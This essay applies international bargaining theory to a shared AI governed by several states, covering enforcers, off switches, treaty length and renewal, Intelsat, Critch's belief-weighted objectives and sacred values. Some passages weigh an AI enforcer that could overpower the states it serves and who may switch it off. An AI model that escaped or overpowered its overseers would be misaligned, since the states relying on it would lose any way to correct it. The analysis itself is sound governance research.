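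Governments could have overturned these rulings by amending the treaty, but an amendment needed the consent of every member, and some members usually liked the rulings. National judges also applied the rulings, so a government that wanted to ignore the Court would have had to defy its own judges. Members did sometimes act together, as in 1992, when they agreed to a protocol that limited the effect of a costly ruling on pensions.

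The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body also became more powerful than member countries had planned, but one country was able to disable it. Its judges' terms expired, and appointing new ones required every country's agreement. The United States, which accused the body of exceeding its authority, blocked new appointments, and by December 2019 too few judges remained to hear appeals. The need for unanimity had protected the European Court, because any country satisfied with the court could block an amendment.

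The designers of an AI enforcer would face the same choice. If it needed regular approval from every partner, a partner planning to cheat could first stop it by withholding approval. If it ran until every partner agreed to stop it, a partner that benefited from its mistakes could keep it running.

### An agent stronger than its principals

The European Court of Justice has no army, so it depends on governments and national courts to carry out its judgments. Germany's Constitutional Court refused to accept one in 2020, and Britain left the European Union. International staff also need salaries, buildings and permission to enter countries. Governments may find these staff hard to control, but can always stop cooperating with them.

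If an enforcer could overpower all the states it serves, they would no longer be delegating authority to it by the definition that Hawkins and colleagues use, because they could not take the authority back. They could still detect problems by monitoring it, but they would have no way to act on them. They would have to get its aims right before they switched it on, using methods of checking that are still unreliable, and any mistake could be permanent.

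The partners could try to make the enforcer stronger than any one of them but weaker than all of them together. When A had a strength of 60 and B had 40, the enforcer needed more than 20 to protect B. A and B could still defeat it together as long as it had less than 100. If A's strength rose to 90 and B's fell to 10, the enforcer would need between 80 and 100. The range narrows as power becomes more unequal, so the partners would have the least room for error when the weaker one most needed protection. They would also have to agree that the enforcer had gone wrong, and they might not if it favoured one of them.

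An off switch raises a similar problem:

| Who can switch the enforcer off | If one partner wants to cheat | If the enforcer malfunctions |
|---|---|---|
| Either partner alone | It can switch the enforcer off first | Either partner can stop it |
| Both partners together | It cannot switch the enforcer off alone | They can stop it only if both agree |
| Nobody | It cannot switch the enforcer off | Nobody can stop it |

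Letting either partner switch the AI off seems safest while nobody can reliably check its aims. A partner could then escape enforcement, but everyone would see it do so, and the other partner would at least be warned. This would modestly improve on today's treaties but would not solve Powell's problem, because a state about to become dominant might not care about giving a warning.

Partners could protect a shared AI's objectives without giving any machine an army by storing its weights so that changing them requires a digital key from each partner. Neither could then retrain the system alone, and they would need to trust the lock rather than the AI's motives. But the lock would not stop a partner from secretly building a second AI, so they would still need inspectors and a believable response to cheating.

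## How long the bargain should last, and how it can be reopened

Two partners who each hold a key to a shared AI must still decide how long its objectives should stand before either can ask for new ones. Permanent terms protect a partner that expects to grow weaker, but they would lock in any mistakes, and nobody negotiating today knows what the system will be able to do in twenty years. The length of a deal also affects whether the partners sign one at all.

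### Why a longer deal is harder to sign

Fearon's 1998 model has two states and two possible deals. Each state prefers a different deal, but both would rather have either than none. In the first stage, each holds out for the deal it prefers, although waiting leaves it worse off, until one gives in. In the second stage, they carry out the deal. Either state can gain by cheating until the other notices and stops cooperating for good.

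Suppose state 1 gets x a year from the deal it prefers and y from the other, while state 2 gets 1 − x and 1 − y from those same deals. Each year without a deal, they lose c₁ and c₂ respectively. The discount rate, r, is how fast a payoff loses value with each year of delay, so at 10 percent the discount factor is about 0.9.

If state 1 outlasts its rival, it gains (x − y)/r, which is today's value of having the better deal for ever. Each year of waiting costs it y + c₁, because it goes without the worse deal and bears the cost of having none. Fearon looks for an outcome in which neither state knows when the other will give in, and waiting is exactly as good as conceding. State 2 must then give in at a yearly rate of r(y + c₁)/(x − y), and state 1 at a rate of r(1 − x + c₂)/(x − y). Together they end the talks at the rate

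λ = r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)]/(x − y)

and the chance of a deal within t years is 1 − e^(−λt).

In Fearon's example, x is 1, y is 0, and each state's payoff without a deal is −5 a year. Compared with no deal, the worse deal is therefore worth 5 a year to a state and the better one 6, or 20 percent more. The formula gives λ = 10r. At a discount rate of 10 percent, λ is 1 and the chance of a deal within a year is 63 percent, the figure Fearon gives. At 1 percent, λ is 0.1 and the chance falls to about 10 percent.

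The same patience makes the deal easier to enforce. Suppose a state that cheats gains 2 a year until the other side notices, then loses 5 a year forever. The state with the worse deal is more tempted to cheat, but it keeps its word if detection takes less than ln(7/2)/r years, where r is its annual discount rate.

| Discount rate | Chance of a deal within a year | Average wait for a deal | Slowest detection that still deters cheating |
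|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 95% | 4 months | 4 years |
| 10% | 63% | 1 year | 12.5 years |
| 1% | 10% | 10 years | 125 years |

Very patient states would hardly ever break this deal, but they might take a decade to sign it. The delay would cancel out the expected gain from holding out for better terms, so each state expects to end up no better off than if it had accepted the worse deal on the first day.

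These figures are for the least efficient outcome the model allows. If there were an even chance that one state would give in immediately, the chance of a deal within a year at a 1 percent rate would be 55 percent instead of 10 percent.

The restriction to two deals matters more, because states can usually split the difference. In most models, states that know each other's position and can make any offer they like agree immediately, however patient they are. Long delays can return when each side is unsure how badly the other needs a deal. A state then proves its toughness by waiting, and it has to wait longer if waiting does it little harm. Fearon concedes that bargaining theory gives no clear answer here, so his result shows that patience can cause a stalemate, not that it usually will.

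### What happened in trade and arms talks

Fearon found some support for the model in negotiations under the GATT, the trade agreement that preceded the World Trade Organization. In the Kennedy Round, governments made the key concessions only in May 1967, just before the US president's authority to negotiate ran out. In the Uruguay Round, the United States and the European Community let such deadlines pass while each waited for the other to back down over farm subsidies. Neither seemed very worried about cheating. Fearon argues that they bargained so hard because they expected the result to bind them.

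His other main case is the early Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union expected to face each other for a long time, which should have helped them enforce a deal, yet they kept building weapons. The Soviet refusal to admit inspectors is part of the reason. But in June 1955 the US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power without getting enough in return. He was willing to pay for an arms race because he expected the other side to give in first.

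Satellites made it possible to count missiles. In the talks that led to the SALT I agreements of 1972, the main obstacles were which missiles to count and how many each side could keep.

This evidence is suggestive at best, because Fearon could not measure how much leaders discount the future and used the expected length of a deal as a rough substitute. Border disputes and civil wars, where a settlement is expected to last, often drag on, while governments quickly agree to support a currency for a few months. But a currency deal is also simpler, and much less depends on it. Trade talks can stall because the issues are complicated or because leaders need time to win support at home. The record is also biased, because states that expect cheating may never start serious talks. In a study of actual negotiations, cheating will therefore look like a smaller obstacle than it is.

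### Terms that an AI could hold in place

Leaders discount a deal partly because it may not last, since governments fall and events make old agreements useless. Suppose two governments discount the future by 1 percent a year out of impatience and by another 9 percent because something might end their deal. A reliable AI that could hold the terms in place whatever happened would remove the 9 percent. In Fearon's example, the chance of signing within a year would then fall from 63 percent to 10 percent.

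Better terms are also worth more the longer the deal lasts. At a discount rate of 1 percent, an extra unit a year is worth about 5 units today if it lasts five years and 100 if it lasts forever. A state that was sure of winning in the end could go without a deal for up to about eighteen years and still come out ahead if the better terms were permanent, but for slightly less than one year if they lasted only five.

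Better enforcement might therefore make talks both more serious and more difficult. In Fearon's model, states have no reason to bargain hard over terms that nobody will keep, so they can simply sign a vague declaration. If the AI enforcers discussed earlier worked, states would have reason to bargain hard over every clause.

Fear of the alternative has the opposite effect, making an early deal more likely. If each government expected to lose 50 a year without a deal instead of 5, because a race might end in disaster, the chance of a deal within a year would return to 63 percent even at a discount rate of 1 percent. Governments would have to share this fear, since one that thought a race was fairly safe could hold out against one that did not.

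A large group can also pressure a partner that holds out. During talks on the Single European Act, the 1986 treaty that prepared the European single market, France and Germany let Britain know that they might form a free trade area without it. Countries planning a shared AI could threaten to build it without a reluctant partner, but the threat would have little effect on a country whose chips or researchers they needed.

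### Why most treaties end

States often avoid the problem by signing for a limited time. *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos, 2019) examines a random sample of 234 agreements from the United Nations Treaty Series and finds that states design most of them to end. *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos, 2020) reports that over 80 percent of economic agreements have a limited duration, compared with just over half of environmental agreements.

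In the same sample, 70 percent of agreements let a party withdraw, and 19 percent have an escape clause, which lets a party suspend some duties temporarily without leaving. States have good reason to write these provisions down, because the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties presumes that a party may not leave a treaty that has no clause on termination or withdrawal.

Koremenos explains time limits mainly by uncertainty. A state may refuse to sign if it fears that events will turn a good bargain into a bad one, and an end date limits the damage. Statistical tests in *Contracting around International Uncertainty* support this. States use end dates more when the future is harder to predict and when they are more risk-averse.

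Her best example is coffee. The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 gave each exporting country a quota, which also determined its votes. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers, whose output was growing fast, wanted room to expand. A limited term made agreement possible. The members kept cooperating through a series of agreements, none of which lasted very long. They changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and by then Brazil's share had fallen from 39.2 to 30.8 percent.

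Koremenos also denies that a permanent treaty is a more serious commitment. The United States has ratified human rights treaties with no end date partly because they are vague and require little of it, whereas the coffee agreements changed what governments did. Partners in a shared AI could avoid a serious commitment in the same way, by agreeing permanently that it should benefit both their peoples and leaving every real dispute to whoever interprets that phrase.

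The coffee precedent has a weakness, however. Brazil lost 8.4 percentage points over two decades, which gave everyone time to adjust. A large quota also earned a country more money for five years without giving it control of the next negotiation, whereas directing a powerful AI for five years might give a partner that control.

### Intelsat's two agreements

Intelsat, the consortium that built the first global network of communications satellites, began under temporary terms. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements in August 1964, only two years after Congress passed a law calling for such a network.

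Each member's votes depended on its expected use of the system, which the negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic and long-distance domestic calls, such as those between the mainland United States and Hawaii. This gave the United States 60.1 percent of the votes, with a guarantee that its share would never fall below 50.5 percent. COMSAT, which represented the United States, also managed the system.

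The allies still had some influence. For fourteen kinds of important decision, the United States needed another 12.5 percent of the votes, which meant winning over some Europeans. On budgets, contracts, launches and the satellites, the requirement fell to 8.5 percent after sixty days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly that share, so the Europeans could delay a decision but not block it. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

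In return for these favourable terms, the United States promised to negotiate permanent ones later. Talks began in 1969, Japan and Australia proposed a compromise, and the definitive agreements took effect in February 1973. They capped the American share at 40 percent, however much it used the system. COMSAT had to give up management by 1979, and members gained a procedure for setting up regional systems, which the United States had wanted to keep banned.

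American officials had expected their technical lead to shrink and Europe to bargain from a stronger position later, so they tried to make the interim period last as long as possible. They accepted the trade because they were in a hurry. They wanted a quick success in the space race, new transatlantic cables threatened the commercial case for satellites, and the telephone company AT&T was planning a network that would mainly have served rich countries.

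They also thought the early decisions would matter most. While it had control, the United States secured satellites in geostationary orbit, which stay above one point on the equator. These needed simpler ground stations than AT&T's design did, so they suited poor countries and troops abroad. By the time the United States lost its majority, it already had the kind of network it wanted.

The Europeans had considered threatening to build a rival system but concluded that they lacked the technology. For them, a few years of American control with a promise of better terms was the best deal available. The United States could also safely keep its promise, because its armed forces had their own satellites and did not depend on a majority in Intelsat.

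### A leader that is pulling ahead

The trade worked because everyone expected the American lead to shrink. Suppose states A and B divide 100 units by Nash's solution and reopen the terms later. A's share is 50 plus half the difference between its fallback and B's.

| A's advantage | Difference in fallbacks now | A's share now | Difference when talks reopen | A's share then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
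| Shrinking | 20 | 60 | −20 | 40 |
| Growing | 20 | 60 | 60 | 80 |

If A's advantage is shrinking, new talks will help B, and A can offer them in exchange for a quick signature. If it is growing, new talks will help A, so A would gladly sign a temporary deal, but B would have reason to fear its end. To repeat what the United States did in the 1960s, A would have to promise to give up votes just when it needed B least, and B would have little reason to believe it. Forethought accepts that the United States may be less willing to make the trade if its dominance in AI is increasing.

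Allies have more to offer in AI than they had in satellites, because the most advanced chips come from Taiwan and the machines needed to make them come from the Netherlands. Their bargaining power could decline if the United States built its own chip industry or acquired enough chips, so they have a reason to insist on good permanent terms early.

MacAskill drafts a treaty for an "Intelsat for AGI" in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He presents it as a rough plan and expects many details to be wrong. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and four countries important to the chip industry: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52 percent of the shares, and the other founders would hold 15 percent between them. Countries that did not try to build their own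 frontier AI would share 10 percent, and later members could buy the remaining 23 percent.

The United States could make ordinary decisions alone, but amending the treaty or changing the basic constraints on the AI's objectives would take two-thirds of the votes. The United States and all the other founders together would have 67 percent, just enough. No group of states could reach two-thirds without the United States.

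Under this rule, the United States might be able to reach two-thirds of the votes alone, because companies could buy shares but would not get votes. If they bought the whole 23 percent and only the other shares counted, the United States would have 52 of the 77 votes, or about 67.5 percent. MacAskill's outline of the plan prevents this by also requiring the consent of two-thirds of the founders. The draft treaty's voting rule mentions only the share of votes, and should include that requirement too.

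Like Intelsat's first agreement, the treaty would be temporary. Members would have to settle definitive terms within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. If necessary, an expert committee would decide when AGI had arrived. Microsoft and OpenAI relied on a similar declaration before replacing it with fixed dates. The treaty's 2045 deadline would help only if AGI came late.

The most serious difference from Intelsat is the timing. The satellite partners negotiated their permanent terms after the leader's advantage had shrunk, whereas MacAskill's founders might negotiate theirs when the leader's advantage was greater than ever. To prevent this, he proposes placing half of the project's data centres outside the United States and giving every founder a switch that can shut them down. If the technology allowed it, the founders would also hold separate parts of the encrypted model,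 and two-thirds of them would have to agree before anyone could use the model. These measures might preserve the smaller countries' bargaining power until the talks began, as long as the United States had not secretly trained another model.

### Review, expiry and exit

Twelve states signed the Antarctic Treaty in December 1959, and it took effect on June 23, 1961 (Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *Antarctic Treaty*, 2013). The treaty let any party with a vote at the regular meetings call a review conference after thirty years (English text in East Germany's law gazette, *Gesetzblatt der DDR*, 1975). Forethought suggests that this provision may have made the treaty possible, because the signatories did not know how valuable Antarctica's resources would be.

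No party called a conference when the Antarctic Treaty's first thirty years were up in 1991. Instead, that October the parties signed a protocol that made Antarctica a natural reserve, as NTI's *Antarctic Treaty* describes, and banned mining there. If they had agreed on nothing, the original treaty would have continued.

With an expiry date, by contrast, the parties return to their fallbacks if they cannot agree on new terms. Suppose two partners with fallbacks of 20 share 100 units equally, and A's fallback then rises to 40. If the deal expires, A can demand 60. If there is only a review, the equal split continues until both accept something else, so A can get more only by offering B a concession or openly breaking the deal. A review clause therefore protects a partner that has become weaker, but it also lets a partner that benefits from a mistake keep the mistake in place.

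Expiry can also cause the race the deal was supposed to prevent. Suppose each partner can raise its fallback from 20 to 40 by spending 4 units on a private AI before the talks reopen. If only A does so, it ends up with 56 and B with 40. If both do, they still split the 100 units equally, and each has 46 after subtracting the 4 it spent. Each does better by spending, whatever the other does, but if both spend, they end up worse off than if neither had. Forethought warns that the original deal might unravel as a result.

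The Washington Naval Treaty, for example, was to run until the end of 1936 and to continue after that unless a member gave two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934, in time to leave at the earliest possible date. Its navy had already begun planning the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice as heavy as the treaty allowed, and started building it in 1937.

Partners in a shared AI could reduce this danger by letting different terms end at different times. They could revisit the system's priorities in medicine and energy every few years, because winning that argument would add little to anyone's power. Limits on private AI projects and shares of computing power should stay in force during talks, because a partner would try to build up its own projects and computing power beforehand.

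The right interval between renewals would be hard to choose. If the length of task that AI systems can complete kept doubling every 3.6 months, the pace METR reported in November 2026, it would grow about a hundred-thousandfold in five years. A five-year term suited the coffee trade but could be far too long for an AI treaty. But a treaty that came up for renewal every six months would keep its members negotiating permanently and give them a constant reason to improve their fallbacks.

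Forethought suggests a twenty-year deal covering only resources likely to be useful in that time. The parties could avoid permanent commitments while they were unsure how their values would develop. But if one party were much stronger when the terms were renegotiated, the new terms would favor it, and the weaker party would lose much of what it had gained by signing early.

A compromise would be to fix each partner's share of control permanently but let partners change how they use it. Forethought raises the possibility of limiting early deals to who owns future resources, without settling what the owners do with them. Partners could similarly fix how much weight each has in a shared AI's decisions and let each revise what it asks for. This would help where they can pursue their aims separately, but less with safety limits, which have to be the same for everyone.

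Leaving a shared AI would also be more complicated than leaving a treaty. A country that leaves a coffee agreement still has its coffee, but a partner that leaves a shared AI needs a copy of the model and computers to run it on, or its right to leave is of little use. Once it has them, it can retrain the model without the limits it had accepted. Making it easier to leave therefore gives the partners more protection from each other's unfair demands, but makes the limits less reliable.

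### When the partners disagree about the future

Some changes in the terms need no new talks, because the partners can write them into the AI's objectives at the start. In Critch's theorem, for example, weight shifts towards the principal whose beliefs better predicted what the AI observed.

Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, give the example of a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90 percent sure that it will be red, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will be green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives Alice the whole cake when it is red and Bob the whole cake when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer to bet on the colour.

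In the general case, the machine chooses the action that maximises

w₁P₁E₁ + w₂P₂E₂

where w₁ and w₂ are the starting weights. P₁ is the probability that principal 1's beliefs gave in advance to everything the machine has since observed, and E₁ is how much principal 1 would expect to benefit from the action. P₂ and E₂ are the same quantities for principal 2. If the two always made the same predictions, P₁ and P₂ would be equal and the relative weights would never change.

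Suppose governments A and B start with equal weights. A thinks the chance that the economy will grow quickly in any given year is 80 percent, and B thinks it is 40 percent. After one year of fast growth, the ratio of A's weight to B's is 0.5 × 0.8 to 0.5 × 0.4, or two to one.

| What the AI has observed | A's weight | B's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 50% |
| One slow year | 25% | 75% |
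| One fast year | 67% | 33% |
| Three fast years in a row | 89% | 11% |
| Five fast years in a row | 97% | 3% |

Before the first year, A expects its weight to rise to 58 percent on average (0.8 × 67 + 0.2 × 25), and B expects the same for its own, so both would be pleased to sign.

Fixed voting shares cannot produce this result. If Alice's weight in the robot's decision is fixed between one third and two thirds, the robot cuts the cake in half whatever its colour. If her weight is higher, she gets the whole cake, and if it is lower, Bob does. Even at the exact thresholds, where the robot is indifferent between two divisions, either Alice or Bob can expect no more than 20. Intelsat's voting shares changed with members' use of the network, not with the accuracy of their forecasts. Later negotiations could not replace the bet either, because once Bob has seen a red cake he has no reason to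 give up his half.

For the same reason, the loser will want to leave the bargain. After three fast years, B has only 11 percent of the weight in a system it helped to build, just because it was wrong about growth. It may now do much better with its own AI. Critch lists this as an unsolved problem, since the theorem doesn't account for what the principals could get without a deal. Critch and Russell say that such contracts could help negotiations succeed, provided that the principals still uphold them once the bets are settled.

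Bob will get none of the cake, so he has nothing to lose by wrecking it. If the loser is more than about 26 percent likely to do this, the bet is worth less than 20 to each of them, and they should agree to split the cake equally instead. A review clause creates a similar problem. B could use it to ask for equal weights again, and if A expected B to succeed, the bet would be worth much less to A from the start.

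The theorem also assumes that the principals know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Real governments may hide what they know or misstate their beliefs to get better terms. If B learned that A was eager to bet on fast growth, B might reasonably suspect that A knew something B did not. A government might also try to influence the result of the bet, for example by holding back its economy for a year.

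Partners could make the bet safer by limiting how far the weights can shift. If neither weight could fall below 25 percent, A would reach its maximum of 75 percent after two fast years and stay there even if more fast years followed. Both partners would give up some of the gains available under the theorem. But B would keep a quarter of the weight after losing, and might decide that staying was still better than leaving.

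## Bargaining over values instead of territory, money or arms

A partner with a quarter of the weight in a shared AI's decisions can expect to get something when the AI divides cake, energy or computing time, but may get nothing when a question has only two answers. Suppose government A wants the AI to help terminally ill people end their lives if they ask, government B wants it to refuse, and both care equally. An AI that maximises the weighted sum of their satisfaction will follow whichever government has more weight, so A gets its rule everywhere whether it has 51 percent of the weight or 75 percent.

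### Why computing power is easier to share than a rule

Partners can split computing power in any proportion. They can also trade it against other goods, so a government that receives only 40 percent may be satisfied if it also gets cheap chips. And they can use their shares separately, because what one partner runs on its machines usually doesn't affect the other's. Money has the same advantages. Arms can also be divided and traded, but one state's missiles threaten the other.

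A rule on assisted dying is harder to bargain over than territory, money or arms. Intermediate rules exist. Oregon, for example, lets doctors help only patients they expect to die within six months. But a government that regards the practice as killing would not see such a limit as half a victory, and it might be insulted by an offer of computer chips in exchange for its agreement. If one AI applies one rule to everybody, governments that disagree cannot each live by their own rule.

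This last difficulty shrinks if the AI can serve each government within its own sphere. Suppose each government gets 10 units of satisfaction when its rule applies to its own citizens, and s more when the rule also applies to the other's citizens. If the AI can follow only one rule, a fair draw gives each government an even chance of 10 + s, worth (10 + s)/2 on average. If the AI can follow a different rule in each country, each government gets 10 for certain.

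| s, the value of imposing the rule abroad | One rule for everyone, chosen by a draw | A separate rule in each country |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 each | 10 each |
| 4 | 7 each | 10 each |
| 10 | 10 each | 10 each |
| 16 | 13 each | 10 each |

Separate rules are better for both governments as long as each cares more about the rule at home than the one abroad. OpenSeek's two fine-tuned versions would allow separate rules on many questions. They would help much less if a government believed that assisted dying was murder, since it might object just as strongly when the patient was foreign. The partners would still need common safety limits, because people in both countries would suffer if the AI escaped human control or helped someone make a pathogen.

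### Whether some stakes really are indivisible

Fearon had historical reasons to doubt that indivisible stakes cause many wars. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. The Franco-Prussian War of 1870 grew out of a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne. The rivals could in principle have taken turns, but Fearon thinks probably no one thought of this, because alternating kings would have broken too many conventions to work in Spain.

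He also observes that leaders in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries could not trade land as easily as seventeenth-century princes had, partly because of nationalism. The land was as easy to divide as before, but people's attitudes to it had changed. Attitudes could also make an AI's objectives harder to trade.

The political scientist Ron Hassner argues on his page *holy places* that sacred sites, unlike other land, cannot be divided. He attributes this to how believers experience the sacred. His cases include the Temple Mount in Jerusalem, which Muslims call the Haram el-Sharif, where failed negotiations led to clashes in 2000, and Ayodhya in India, where competing Hindu and Muslim claims led to the destruction of a mosque in 1992. He considers optimism about sharing such places dangerous and thinks coexistence is possible only at small folk sites that matter little to either religion.

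This is probably too pessimistic. In Biberach, a town in southern Germany, Catholics and Protestants have shared the main parish church since the sixteenth century, holding services at different times. In *Why Sacred Lands Are Not Indivisible*, Sosis argues more narrowly that people think of sacred land differently from a house of worship, a cemetery or a holy object, which have clearly defined boundaries. A dispute over a holy land may therefore be easier to settle than one over a single shrine within it.

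Goddard (2006), in *Uncommon Ground*, traces indivisibility to the negotiations themselves. Political leaders justify their claims in whatever way will win them supporters. Some of these justifications make it impossible to recognise the other side's claim, and leaders may not foresee this when they choose them. Goddard applies the theory to Ulster and argues that its indivisibility resulted from the arguments rival leaders used as they competed for support over Irish self-rule, and was not inevitable.

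If this is right, governments could make a shared AI's objectives indivisible before the talks began. A government that tells its public it wants the AI to protect patients from pressure to die can accept various safeguards and call the result a success. If it instead says the AI must embody its civilisation, almost any concession will look like betrayal.

### A lottery instead of a war

Powell rejects the idea that indivisible stakes explain war. Suppose A and B are fighting over a prize that only one can have. A would win with a probability of 0.6, and war would destroy a fifth of the prize. Fighting is worth 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 to A and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 to B. If they drew lots with the same odds instead, A could expect 0.6 and B 0.4, so both would do better without dividing the prize.

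The argument applies however complicated the conflict is. Any costly way of settling a dispute gives each side some probability of winning the prize, so both sides would do better with a draw that has the same probabilities without the costs. Powell concludes that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. If B loses the draw, it gets nothing by honouring the result, but fighting is still worth 0.32 to it. A knows this beforehand, so it has little reason to rely on the draw.

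He compares the draw to arbitration in a contract dispute. Both parties would rather accept an arbitrator's decision than pay for a trial with the same chances of winning, but only if the loser cannot go to court anyway.

Partners in a shared AI might find the result of a lottery easier to honour than two princes would. They could choose between their two rules by lot, train the system on the winning one, and lock its weights so that neither partner could change them alone. To escape the result, the loser would have to build another AI or sabotage this one. If it could easily do either, the partners would face the commitment problem again.

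Powell also assumes that the parties care only about the result, not how they reach it. Suppose a government thinks it wrong to gamble with a moral rule or a holy place, and counts agreeing to a draw as a loss of k. In the example, B prefers the draw to fighting only if 0.4 − k is more than 0.32, so k must be below 0.08. For A, k must be below 0.12. A government whose k is above its limit would rather fight.

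Under many moral codes, a government can consistently refuse to draw lots for a shrine and still fight for it, even though war is also a gamble, because people who defend a shrine and lose it have not agreed to give it up. For people who hold such codes, indivisibility can cause a war that no improvement in commitment would prevent, though Powell's theorem still holds for everyone else.

### Who refuses to toss a coin

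*Decisions by coin toss* (Keren and Teigen, 2010) reports an experiment that gives some evidence of how people feel about such draws. Students read about a hospital with one free intensive care bed and two accident victims, a 69-year-old woman and a 32-year-old man who had caused the crash. Of the 61 students who judged the arguments for saving each, 59 percent thought them equally strong. Of another 58 who had to choose what to do, only 17 percent chose to toss a coin.

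The gap remained when Keren and Teigen asked about fairness instead. 76 percent judged the two claims equal, but 36 percent thought a coin toss was the fairest choice. In a version about a kidney transplant, the figures were 53 and 26 percent. Keren and Teigen also cite a Swiss survey about where to put nuclear waste, in which only 26 percent found a lottery acceptable.

None of these people risked war by refusing a coin toss. In the hospital case, a student who disliked the coin could pick a patient instead. The results therefore show that many people dislike drawing lots over serious matters, but not how much they would give up to avoid it. Keren and Teigen also found that people may accept a coin toss when it guards against a biased decision-maker, and rival governments have good reason to suspect each other of bias.

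Some religious people do accept drawing lots for sacred purposes. When the Coptic Orthodox Church chose its pope in 2012, a blindfolded boy drew one of three names from a chalice. The candidates and their supporters accepted the result because they believed God had guided the boy's hand. But the church already considered all three acceptable. People would have to accept much more in a draw between two rival religions, or between permitting and forbidding what one side regards as murder.

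### When money makes an offer worse

A sacred value is a commitment its holder refuses to trade for money or other material goods. Psychologists have found that offering people money to compromise on such a value can make them angrier about the compromise. If this happened when partners negotiated an AI's objectives, they could not rely on the side payments that make territory and trade easier to negotiate.

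The main evidence is *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007), which surveyed 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. All opposed the compromises they were asked about. The researchers called people moral absolutists if they rejected a compromise however much it would benefit their own side. Forty-six percent of the settlers, 54 percent of the students and about four in five of the refugees met this definition.

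Each person then read a hypothetical peace deal. A third of them, chosen at random, saw the basic deal, a third saw the same deal with a material benefit added, and a third saw it with a symbolic concession by the other side. The researchers ran two experiments with each group, including these:

| Group | Basic deal | Material benefit | Symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | Israel gives up 99 percent of the West Bank | The United States pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return |
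| Students | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for 10 years | Israel formally renounces its sacred right to the West Bank |
| Refugees | Palestinians give up the right to return to homes in Israel | The United States and European Union pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel renounces its sacred right to the West Bank |

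People who opposed a compromise without treating the issue as sacred were less hostile to the deal when it offered them more, as ordinary bargaining theory predicts. The better offer made the moral absolutists angrier and more supportive of violence against the deal. Ginges and colleagues found this contrast in every experiment with settlers and students (p < 0.01, one-sided tests), and the absolutist refugees reacted like the other absolutists. The effect was the same in some versions where the added benefit was a life free from the other side's violence instead of money.

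Symbolic concessions made the absolutists less hostile. Among students, the concessions roughly halved the odds of expressing intense anger and disgust at the deal. Among settlers, they cut the odds of intense support for violence by three quarters, and among refugees, they roughly halved the odds of feeling joy at news of a suicide attack. People did not become more confident that the deal would work, which suggests they were reacting to the other side's sacrifice more than to any practical benefit.

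Interviews with politicians gave similar results. Ghazi Hamad, a Hamas spokesman, told the researchers that Israel should apologise for the Palestinians' tragedy in 1948, and that they could then talk about negotiating the right of return. Isaac Ben Israel, a retired Israeli general, said that Israel could deal with Hamas once it recognised Israel's right to exist as a Jewish state. *Sacred barriers to conflict resolution* (Atran, Axelrod and Davis, 2007) gives a practical example from Israel's withdrawal from Gaza. By its account, the prime minister, Ariel Sharon, realised too late that he should have honoured the settlers for making a sacrifice instead of scolding them about its cost.

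All the deals were hypothetical, and people can express outrage in a survey without consequences. Three of the original four researchers also took part in the main follow-up, so it was not an independent replication. In *Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program* (2010), Dehghani, Atran and colleagues surveyed 1,997 Iranians online, most of them male and university-educated. They asked 1,418 people about a deal in which Iran and Israel would both give up nuclear energy. Some versions added $40 billion for Iran, and others threatened new sanctions if it refused.

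When the deal came with money or threats, the 193 people who treated nuclear energy as sacred approved of it less and expected more public anger. The effect on approval was only just significant (p = 0.04, one-sided), while the effect on expected anger was stronger (p = 0.013). Dehghani and colleagues also asked whether people thought the deal was a trick, and found that suspicion did not explain the reaction.

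They found no such reaction among another 579 people who answered the same questions about nuclear weapons. But only 75 of them held the weapons programme sacred, and the results of the two experiments did not differ statistically significantly. Money may backfire only for some sacred values, or the second experiment may have been too small to detect the effect.

In 2015 Iran accepted strict limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The deal let it keep enriching uranium, so its leaders could take the material benefits and still say they had defended their right to enrich. Negotiators over an AI's objectives could try the same approach, first recognising a partner's principle and then bargaining over how to apply it.

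Persuasion may also be difficult. *Sacred values in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict*, a later set of studies in the West Bank and Gaza, found that Palestinians who held the central issues sacred were less open to social influence. A fairly small group like this could shrink what Putnam calls a government's win-set if elections or ratification depended on its support. Ginges and colleagues point out that a shift of a few percentage points in a leader's popularity can decide an election.

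### What the German princes agreed in 1555

Rulers have made lasting bargains over matters they held sacred. The best-documented examples come from the Holy Roman Empire, a union of several hundred mostly German territories under an elected emperor. After the Reformation, Catholic and Lutheran princes each believed the other side was leading souls to damnation. They fought in the 1540s and again in 1552, but neither side imposed its faith on the whole Empire.

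In the Peace of Augsburg of 1555, the rulers of the Holy Roman Empire stopped trying to agree on one faith. Each lay prince could choose between Catholicism and Lutheranism for his own territory. Subjects who disagreed with his choice could sell their property and move. In imperial cities where both faiths already had congregations, both could stay.

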